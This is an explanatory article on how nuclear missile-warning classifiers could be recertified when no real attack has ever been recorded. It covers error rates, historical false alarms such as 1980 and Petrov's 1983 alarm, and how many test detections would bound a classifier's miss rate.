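# Recertifying nuclear attack-warning classifiers when no attack ever occurs

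## How missile warning works and what recertification has to establish

A nuclear warning classifier is software that determines, or helps determine, whether sensor data shows a missile attack. Engineers can write its rules by hand or use machine learning to derive them from examples. The United States, Russia and China run warning networks that need such software because satellites that detect rocket exhaust also pick up aurora, solar glare and interference.

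Before a military command relies on a new part of its warning network, it certifies the part, which means formally deciding that it is fit for the job. Someone has to decide again when the software changes, a new satellite replaces an old one, or an adversary fields a new missile. In most fields, the people who renew an approval rely on how the product has performed in service. But no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so a warning classifier's service history contains no *real positive*, meaning data from an actual attack.

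Most of the public detail concerns the American network. It is part of a nuclear command system that some put at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the detail comes from one 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes (2026) went through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since then.

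### One launch, minute by minute

A long-range missile fired from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile fired from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that time.

The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of its exhaust. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), successor to the 1970s Defense Support Program, watch for launches worldwide and send their data to the ground. Crews and software at the Mission Control Station in Colorado combine the data into an event report. According to timings from the mid-1980s, the first alert came about half a minute after launch, and a launch point and heading followed within about two minutes of launch. Newer equipment may well be faster.

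A classifier works at this stage. The 2011 instruction separates *detection*, picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise and known satellites, from *discrimination*, working out from location, heading and similar data whether the event threatens American interests. Software can do much of both. The instruction lets "the sensor system and or operator" generate a notification, so even in 2011 the division of work between machine and crew was loose.

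People then check what goes out. Hayes writes that in the part of the network that warns forces in a region, such as those in South Korea or Qatar, of shorter-range missiles, a peacetime operator must take two separate actions to release a report, for instance by pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may cut this to one. The Missile Warning Center then judges whether the data are real or false. The U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022) places the center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, with a crew on duty around the clock.

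Some minutes after the satellites report a launch, ground radars detect the missile itself, track it and predict where it will land. The radars are in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts, California and elsewhere. When they confirm the satellite report, they satisfy dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physics should agree before anyone declares an attack. In the mid-1980s, radar contact with a long-range missile came three to seven minutes after the satellite report, so both kinds of evidence were available by about the tenth minute of flight.

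The next step is *attack assessment*, the judgement of whether the launches form an attack, how large it is and what its targets are. According to CNN (2018), staff consider the launch site, the likely missile type, the trajectory, its peak height and the possible targets along its path. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, makes the judgement for attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and Strategic Command does so if they cannot.

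The assessment takes place largely by conference call. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) describes how the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference with the other command posts while NORAD's director was still checking with the sensor sites. The director quickly told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. These conferences were routine for foreign launches of every sort. The President joins only if the commanders see a threat.

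Estimates of how long the President then has to decide depend on which steps are subtracted. A counterstrike needs a launch sequence of at least five minutes, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). Subtracting that and the first ten minutes from thirty leaves at most fifteen, and gathering and briefing people uses up part of that. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three at best. These figures apply if the President wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads reach them; he may also wait. But nobody in the chain has time to re-examine the sensor data at length, and an early wrong label may pass far up the chain before someone catches it.

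### Four outcomes and two error rates

Every time a classifier reports on the question "is this an attack?", one of four things happens.

| | Classifier reports an attack | Classifier reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | Hit | Miss |
| **No attack is under way** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Each row yields one error rate:

- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
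- Miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)

The false alarm rate is the share of non-attack cases that the classifier labels as an attack. The miss rate is the share of attacks that it would fail to label as one, and the detection probability is one minus the miss rate. The *operational record* is everything the deployed classifier has received and reported in service. It gains non-attack cases every day but contains no attacks, so it has no hits or misses. Calculating the miss rate from that record means dividing zero by zero, so the rate is undefined, not zero.

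For a given classifier and given sensors, improving one of the two rates worsens the other. Most classifiers produce a score and report an attack when the score passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter or more unusual attacks but also lets through more glare and harmless launches. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust this balance, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Under the same instruction, Strategic Command sets the balance differently for different users of the same satellites. Troops within range of a short-range missile have so little time that their commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, a policy called "assured" warning. Strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear decision, must be "unambiguous". Hayes considers that requirement close to delusional, since real information usually arrives degraded.

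A certificate also has to state whether it covers identifying missiles or recognising a nuclear attack. There are plenty of positive cases for missiles. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 on a quiet shift at the Colorado station, and hundreds may fly in a day during a regional war. There are no positive cases for a nuclear attack. The official terms for errors apply to single missiles. The instruction defines a "false report" as a released report of something that did not occur or that fell short of the release criteria, and a "mission failure" as a qualifying missile event that an operator did not release. Strategic Command can therefore count missed launches, and a low count is useful, but a system could report every launch correctly and still fail to recognise a particular pattern of launches as an attack.

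Some false alarms in the chain do not come from a classifier. In 1979 someone loaded a test disk into NORAD's live computers and produced a false attack warning, which officials took three minutes to recognise as false. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip put false attack signals on the screens of other command posts. No sensor or classifier had misidentified anything in either case. Anyone estimating the error rates of a classifier or of the whole chain has to separate the classifier's errors from those of the machinery around it, because the chain can fail even when the classifier is right.

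### What a certificate covers, and what renewing it means

In American practice, certification gives operators permission to use a system for attack warning. Wade's *USSTRATCOM accepts America's newest missile warning payload* explains that when Strategic Command certified the second SBIRS payload in highly elliptical orbit in August 2009, it allowed operators to send the payload's launch reports to commanders through the attack-warning system. *Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), dates the equivalent decision for the first geosynchronous satellite and its ground system to 23 August 2013, after operational tests.

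*Recertification* is a formal decision, made at intervals or after a change, that a deployed system remains fit for a stated use. First certification relies entirely on tests of the system, which has no operational record yet. By recertification, the decision-makers also have an operational record and older test results, some of which describe a version of the software that no longer exists. The work therefore consists largely of deciding which of the old evidence still applies.

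The American network has been through something like recertification. Air Force testers ran a dedicated evaluation of a new version of the SBIRS ground system from June to August 2016, alongside a trial period of operations, and also used data from earlier tests by the contractor and the programme office. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, asked that tests of the following version include "comprehensive threat representation", meaning a full range of the missiles the system might have to recognise. More recently, Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture* announced the formal acceptance of new mobile ground stations to replace equipment from the 1960s. The Missile Warning Center is responsible for controlling changes and overseeing operational tests across the network, which the Space Force values at $1.8 billion. A 2022 Air Force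 notice, reposted by InstantMarkets, called for regression tests, which check that a change has broken nothing that used to work, to bring new data sources to "an approved operational state".

These approvals concern satellites, ground stations and data feeds. A classifier is approved as one component among many, and the standard it has to meet is not public. Strategic Command's instruction lists ten measures of effectiveness for theatre warning, but all ten are redacted.

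A new adversary missile can raise a classifier's miss rate even if the classifier has not changed. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. Recertification therefore has to establish that both the false alarm rate and the miss rate are still acceptable for the missiles that exist now. The operational record provides direct evidence about the false alarm rate, but evidence about the miss rate has to come from elsewhere.

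### Machine learning in the chain: the public record in 2026

No government has published a description of a machine-learned classifier used in its nuclear attack warning, with its error rates or the terms of its approval. The public record consists of scattered official statements, one recent American request for software, and a Chinese research literature.

Strategic Command included a section on AI in nuclear command in its statement to Congress for the first time in 2025, and its commander called AI "central" to modernising the system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect strategic warning to be one of AI's two main uses there, with software that fuses data from many sensors to cut false alarms and confirm threats sooner. They say they infer this from official priorities and hints. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires a human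 "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. That requirement covers warning, but it does not specify how much of the raw evidence the human sees.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools that turn scattered sensor data into a running picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported the request on 11 September, and responses were due on the 24th. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports, and shows a result within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. The software's alerts must carry confidence scores and work whether an analyst is in the loop,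 a human only supervises, or the process is fully automated. DIU also wants the software to update its models of weapons performance continuously, and it favours bidders who can supply synthetic data and automated retraining.

Those requirements don't tie the tool to nuclear attack warning, and DIU requested prototypes rather than a deployed system. But the features it wants would make recertification harder if they were ever used in the warning chain. A classifier that retrains itself in service may change from month to month, and evaluators would have to decide for each version which old test results still apply.

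*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) surveys Chinese technical papers by authors with military ties. Several use AI-assisted models to identify a missile by combining different sensors' measurements of its characteristics. One study, by people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aims to make recognition faster and more automated. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will sort real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried chiefly about false negatives (misses), an emphasis American military analysts did not share. All of this is evidence of interest in AI, but Richter and Tom say that the secrecy around China's system rules out a confident judgement about how it reaches a nuclear warning.

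Falcone and colleagues open their article in the magazine *War on the Rocks* with a scene that is fictional, according to a note at the end, and should not be counted as part of this record. Technical Sergeant Jack Nichols is at a Colorado base in 2028 when a machine-learning system reports an incoming missile. He cannot access the raw data and has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it.

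Outside the story, they argue that missile launches are so rare that developers will have to train such systems on simulations, that the simulations will depend on intelligence that may be wrong, and that real events may offer too few chances to check the result. Meanwhile, the system will correctly report "no attack" every day, which tends to make people overestimate its accuracy. The officials responsible for renewing its certificate will have that long record of correct reports, and they must decide what evidence could justify renewal when nobody has ever recorded the event the system exists to detect.

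## What years without an attack can and cannot measure

Suppose a warning classifier has judged a million cases in service and raised 20 false alarms. The officials renewing its certificate can estimate the false alarm rate at 20 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 31 in a million. More years of service will narrow that interval. But they can learn nothing about the miss rate from cases that include no attack, however many there are.

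### Why the miss rate drops out

Call the false alarm rate f and the miss rate m. If no attack takes place, each case ends in a false alarm with probability f or in a correct silence with probability 1 − f. Assuming that the cases are independent and f stays constant, the probability of getting exactly k false alarms in N cases is

P(k false alarms in N cases) = C(N, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the N cases were the false alarms. Statisticians call this expression the *likelihood* when they use it to compare possible values of the unknown rates. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, the evaluator multiplies the earlier belief in each value by its likelihood. The expression does not contain m. A classifier that would miss 1% of attacks and one that would miss 99% are therefore equally likely to produce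 the same record, provided they have the same false alarm rate. An evaluator who thought the two equally plausible at the start has no reason to change that view.

If A attacks had occurred and the classifier had missed s of them, the likelihood would include another factor, mˢ × (1 − m)ᴬ⁻ˢ. With no attacks, both exponents are zero, so the factor equals 1 for every m between 0 and 1.

The record can still shift an evaluator's estimate of the miss rate m if the evaluator believes it is related to the false-alarm rate f. Engineers who kept false alarms low may have been competent enough to keep misses low too, in which case few false alarms suggest few misses. Or the classifier may be quiet because it is insensitive, in which case few false alarms suggest many misses. No amount of attack-free data can show which belief is right. For any given value of f, the data leave the evaluator's belief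 about m unchanged.

Officials can be confident that every case in the operational record was a non-attack, because nobody would overlook the arrival of nuclear warheads. Fraud detection records are less reliable, since a bank's files may list an undetected fraud as an ordinary payment, and a detector's apparent successes can therefore include hidden misses. The attack-warning record is limited instead by containing only non-attacks.

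Studies of rare events usually have at least a few positive examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) defines its rarest category as events that make up between 0 and 1% of a dataset, such as credit card fraud or paper breaks at a paper mill. Researchers can hold back some of the frauds and count how many the software catches, but they can't test an attack-warning classifier this way because there are no real attacks to hold back.

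A closer parallel comes from reactor security, where engineers want to detect intruders who feed false sensor readings into a plant's controls. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, say that without real-world data nobody can validate such detectors, "especially the false negative rates". Their detector learns only from normal operation and flags departures from it, so training it requires no attacks, but measuring how many it misses still requires attacks of some kind. They report accuracy above 93%, with under 1% false positives, for replayed signals in data from Purdue University's reactor. These results don't establish how well the detector would perform against a real intruder, and a missile-warning classifier built the same way would have the same gap.

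### A stricter threshold looks like pure improvement

Suppose a classifier's scores for ordinary cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for attacks would follow the same curve centred on 6. The two groups are far apart, so this is a good classifier.

| Threshold | False alarms per million ordinary cases | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 0.135% |
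| 4 | 32 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 15.9% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Never reports an attack | 0 | 100% |

Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 cuts the false alarm rate from 0.135% to about 0.003%, but raises the miss rate from 0.135% to about 2.3%. Officials who compare the operational records before and after the change will see false alarms fall from 1,350 to 32 per million cases. They won't see the higher miss rate, because misses can occur only during an attack. Each further increase in the threshold will look like another success. The detector in the last row will have the best record because it never fires, though it would miss every attack.

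The third column of the table depends on the assumption that attacks would score around 6, which is true by construction in this example. For a real classifier, someone has to estimate the position and width of the curve of attack scores using evidence from outside the operational record.

### What drift monitoring sees

Operators of deployed software often watch for *drift*, a change over time in the data it receives or the scores it gives. A monitor on a warning classifier might compare this month's background brightness, number of launches and spread of scores with last year's. It could catch an ageing detector, an unusual season of solar glare or a new source of interference. All these comparisons concern ordinary cases, represented by the curve centred on 0.

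Suppose an adversary fields a missile with a dimmer exhaust, and attacks that use it would score around 4 instead of 6. With the threshold at 4, the miss rate would rise from 2.3% to 50%. Until someone launches the new missile within view of the satellites, their readings won't change, so the monitor can't detect the higher miss rate.

Some faults affect how both ordinary launches and attacks appear in the data. If a satellite's detector loses sensitivity, for example, both will look fainter. A drift alert caused by such a fault is a good reason to suspect that the classifier has become more likely to miss an attack, but an engineer needs a model of how an attack would appear in the weakened sensor's data to estimate how much more likely. A steady monitor is even weaker evidence about the miss rate, because it shows only that ordinary inputs have not changed.

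Even ordinary inputs may change in a crisis, when forces move, exercises multiply and an adversary may jam sensors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. The false alarm rate in the operational record is therefore a peacetime rate, and it may underestimate the rate in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

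### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Commanders who receive an alarm want to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on both error rates and on how likely an attack was in the first place. If p is the probability of an attack before the alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(attack, given an alarm) = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

This illustration treats each day as one case and assumes a one-in-a-million chance of an attack on any given day. If the classifier raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000 and misses 1% of attacks, an alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If the classifier missed half of all attacks instead, that chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000. If it still missed 1% of attacks but raised a false alarm on only one quiet day in 10,000, the chance would rise to about 1 in 100.

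The false alarm rate affects the odds that an alarm is real more than the detection probability does, because the detection probability cannot go above 1. Raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles those odds, whereas the false alarm rate can fall tenfold more than once, and each tenfold fall multiplies the odds by ten. The probability of an attack before the alarm matters as much as the false alarm rate. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original classifier would be about as likely to be real as false.

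By the same rule, when the classifier reports nothing, the probability that an attack is nevertheless under way is roughly p × m. That is one in 100 million with a miss rate of 1%, and one in two million with a miss rate of 50%. Nobody could tell those two classifiers apart by checking whether they were right when they reported nothing.

Commanders therefore have a sound reason to reduce false alarms, and they can see from the operational record whether they have succeeded. But if they do so by raising the threshold, they make each alarm more believable and also make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

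### Counting the alarms of 1979 and 1980

The fullest public count of American false alarms is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated a run of such alarms. They counted the warning conferences, which had three levels. Duty officers held a *missile display conference* first. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have added the President.

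| Conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists the senators' four threat assessment conferences and a fifth on 6 June 1980. The senators' count is probably right. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter within days of the event, mentions only a missile display conference on 6 June. Marsh's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), reproduces NORAD's yearly figures, which also support the senators' count, with two threat assessment conferences in 1979 and two in 1980.

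Only two of the four arose from sensor data. The other two, the test-disk and faulty-chip alarms, were not classifier errors. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and reported a launch and an impact point. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. Two events in 18 months are too few to estimate a classifier's false alarm rate precisely.

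The count also depends heavily on what the analyst calls a false alarm. Marsh's table for 1977 to 1983 contains 999 conferences about possible threats but only six threat assessment conferences. She counts the six, while Sennott and Crissey, whose model she criticises, used the larger category. This choice may also explain why Marsh wrote in March 1985 that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, yet six months later the head of GAO, Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that "false events have not stopped".

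The rate was not constant either. Conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call a conference. Fitting the formula with a single f to those seven years would average over several different systems. A recertification team has to split the record by software version, sensor and operating rules before counting anything. It also needs to know which events went unrecorded. Hart and Goldwater found that, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

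Once analysts have a usable false alarm rate, they can estimate other risks from it. Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as a rate of one false alarm a year and calculated how often two would overlap for long enough that the United States might launch missiles in response. She estimated about once in 19,500 years, assuming false alarms arrive independently. Analysts can't do a similar calculation for misses because they have no yearly rate to start from. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely, because a failure by either sensor can prevent confirmation.

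### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began an investigation, and no one raised the alert. In the early hours of 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

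NORAD then added software to detect any repeat of the fault, and ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce it. The fault recurred on 6 June. According to Brown's memorandum, the new software did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

On 3 June, officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had reported no launches, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because its data took another route.

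The episode revealed a source of false alarms downstream of all the sensors and analysis. One bad part caused three false alarms in ten days, which shows that they can come in clusters. This violates the independence assumed in the formula and in Marsh's estimate. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check messages, added checks on outgoing warnings and installed a display that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving.

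The incident provided no data on misses, because no missiles were on their way. The same fault might have garbled a real warning, but the incident gave no example of that. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the controllers had handled false data well, but asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived after a burst of false data. They left the question open.

Some responses to the false alarms may even have changed the chance of a miss. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data sent directly by the sensors. That change was probably sensible, but it works like a higher threshold for an alert. Later records could show fewer needless alerts, but not whether the extra check would delay or block a justified one. Brown also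 told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". If crews did become more sceptical, the miss rate of the whole chain rose that summer, and the record would not show it because no attack occurred.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Messmer writes that Petrov did so partly because an American attack would hardly consist of five missiles and because the system was relatively untested. Petrov also noted that Soviet ground radars showed nothing, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard-based website. Investigators later traced the alarm to a satellite, Cosmos 1382, that had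 picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

This time the error was in detection. The satellite had recorded real light, and the system had classified it as missile exhaust, so the case belongs in the classifier's record as a false alarm. It showed that such a system's false alarm rate can be far higher than the yearly average when the sun, the clouds and the satellite line up badly. Soviet engineers rewrote the program to filter out reflected sunlight. The following year, according to an analysis on the Russian site armscontrol.ru, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit, over the eastern Atlantic, as a backup. The American missile fields would then always be visible from two angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

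The second viewing angle probably reduced both false alarms and missed launches, because a launch hidden by glare from one direction would be visible from the other. That conclusion comes from optics rather than from the alarm. The software filter is harder to judge, because a filter that discards bright flashes near sunlit clouds might also discard a real launch in the same light. Years without another alarm like Petrov's would show that the filter removes reflections, but not whether it also removes real launches.

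Petrov's judgement is limited as evidence in the same way. His rule that five missiles are too few to be an attack gave the right answer in 1983, but it would also have dismissed a real attack that opened with five missiles, perhaps to destroy command posts. Correctly rejecting one false alarm cannot show how often the rule would reject a real attack.

### How a quiet record breeds trust

Falcone and colleagues expect daily correct reports of "no attack" to produce overconfidence, known as *automation bias*. This overconfidence grows as people move further from the raw data. An operator who interprets radar data sees the faint and ambiguous returns and has to decide whether a missile is there. When an algorithm interprets the data, the operator may see only its conclusion. Falcone and colleagues consider automation bias especially common in the military because of training and trust in the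 organisation.

Their main fear is that people will believe a false alarm and launch missiles in response. The same habit of trusting the classifier could also lead people to believe it when it misses a real attack. An officer who sees something odd on one radar while the classifier reports nothing may defer to a system that has been right every day for ten years.

Counting a classifier's correct answers is misleading if those answers were easy to get right. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, and a classifier that was switched off throughout would have been right on all of them. A working classifier with the false alarm rate used above, one quiet day in a thousand, would have only about a 2.6% chance of getting through ten years without an alarm. A completely silent decade is nearly 40 times as likely from the switched-off classifier as from the working one. An occasional false alarm shows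 that the classifier can still raise an alarm, though not that it would do so in an attack. Officials who find no alarms in the record should check that the classifier still works before they treat the record as evidence of accuracy.

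## How many successful test detections would be enough

Since the operational record contains no attacks, evaluators have to stage them and count how many the classifier detects. If it detects them all, more trials give stronger evidence that its miss rate is low. Whether staged attacks resemble real ones is a separate problem. Even if they do, the calculation below holds only if each trial is an independent draw from the attacks the classifier might face.

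### The bound after a perfect score

A classifier with miss rate m catches one attack with probability 1 − m, and n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If it misses 5% of attacks, it still has a 60% chance of catching ten in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence. Its chance of catching 59 in a row is just under 5%. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after n successes, evaluators set the probability of a perfect score to 5% and solve for m:

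(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% confidence level means that a classifier whose true miss rate is at or above the bound will get a perfect score at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a classifier with a perfect score has a 95% chance of having a miss rate below the bound, because that chance also depends on how good the classifier seemed before the test.

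The last column adds the probability of exactly one miss, n × m × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none. One miss in 299 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and it takes 174 further successes to bring it back to 1%. But if evaluators allow that extension, a classifier that misses 1% of attacks gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. To keep 95% confidence, they would have to plan for the extension from the start and make the test longer.

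Engineers usually fix the cause of a miss, and then they have to restart the count of successes. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes such a case at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. A monitoring device was supposed to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In a series of more than 3,000 randomised tests, it missed some changes just beyond that limit. The device was rounding a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which was undocumented. Engineers changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, which the device passed. They could not have dropped the failures and kept the earlier successes, because those came from a device with different settings.

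### Ten thousand runs can be worth forty

A computer can generate 10,000 simulated attacks overnight from a small number of threat templates. Programmers specify details such as the missile type, launch sites and timing in each template, and the computer then varies the weather, sun angle and sensor noise. All the runs from one template share the same assumptions about how bright the exhaust is and how the missile climbs. A classifier that detects one of them will probably detect the others, so the later runs add little information. If the classifier caught all 10,000 attacks, the bound on its miss rate would be 0.03% only if the runs were independent.

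Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, the result of one run is no help in predicting another from the same template, and at ρ = 1, all the runs from a template have the same result. With N runs in total and r runs per template, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

N ÷ [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

A test with 20 templates, 500 runs per template and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same template has a divisor of 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5, so its 10,000 runs are worth about 40 independent trials. A perfect score then puts an upper bound of about 7% on the miss rate.

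| Correlation within a template | Independent trials that 10,000 runs are worth | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

More runs from the same templates would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, a million runs from 20 templates are equivalent to only 40 independent trials. New templates would help far more. About 150 new templates, with 500 runs each, would bring the bound down to 1%.

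The formula is an approximation here because statisticians derived it for estimating averages, not for perfect scores. It works best if the classifier detects every run from most templates and misses about half the runs from the rest. An exact calculation for that pattern gives a bound of about 7.5%, and every other pattern with the same correlation gives a smaller one. So 7% is a cautious figure if 0.5 is the right correlation.

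Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score. They would need to see whether misses cluster in a few templates, and with no misses the calculation is again zero divided by zero. Every row of the table fits the results equally well. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out the extreme case, in which every test has the same result as the one before. Software that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains.

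Evaluators could roughly estimate the correlation by dimming the simulated missiles until the classifier misses some, then checking whether the misses cluster. They would have to assume that misses of missiles at normal brightness cluster in the same way.

### The limits that software engineers ran into

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors faced a version of this problem decades ago because their software also has to work almost every time. In 1993, two papers described how little testing can prove.

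In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

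Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who concludes after those 1,000 hours that the program will probably last a million must have more or less believed that at the start.

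Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that testers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults early, and those that remain may take years to appear.

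Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely has to act and can be tested much faster than real time. If the flight software received one input a month instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. They doubted that this would help with real-time software, which usually takes in data too fast. A warning classifier also takes in data constantly, but its miss rate concerns only attacks. If a certificate requires a miss rate below 0.1% per attack, evaluators need 2,995 independent trials, which would take about two days at one minute each. It would be harder to find 2,995 attacks different enough to count as independent.

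Butler and Finelli argue that adding a second classifier would not greatly reduce the testing needed, because evaluators would first have to show that the two classifiers' misses are independent. If they were, two separately written classifiers that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss only one attack in 10,000. Evaluators could then show this with about 300 successful trials of each, rather than 30,000 of the pair, but showing independence would take about as much testing as this would save. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for every version. A missile with a dim exhaust, for example, would be difficult for any classifier that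 looks for heat.

### Testing reactor shutdown software

The closest civilian analogue to a warning classifier is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It monitors sensor readings for years and must act on the rare occasion when something goes wrong. Regulators state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to the classifier's miss rate.

The targets are modest by aircraft standards. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, quotes a requirement of less than one failure in 100,000 demands for an emergency shutdown. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tests. According to Salako and Zhao, the target at Britain's Sizewell B power station was one failure in 1,000 demands for the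 software-based shutdown system and one in 10,000 for a hardwired backup.

Engineers test such software by drawing random demands from a model of how they expect the plant to behave. EDF planned to run 50,000 of these tests on the final software release for the new station at Hinkley Point C and claim 99% confidence, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If the software passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate at that confidence will be just under one in 10,000 demands.

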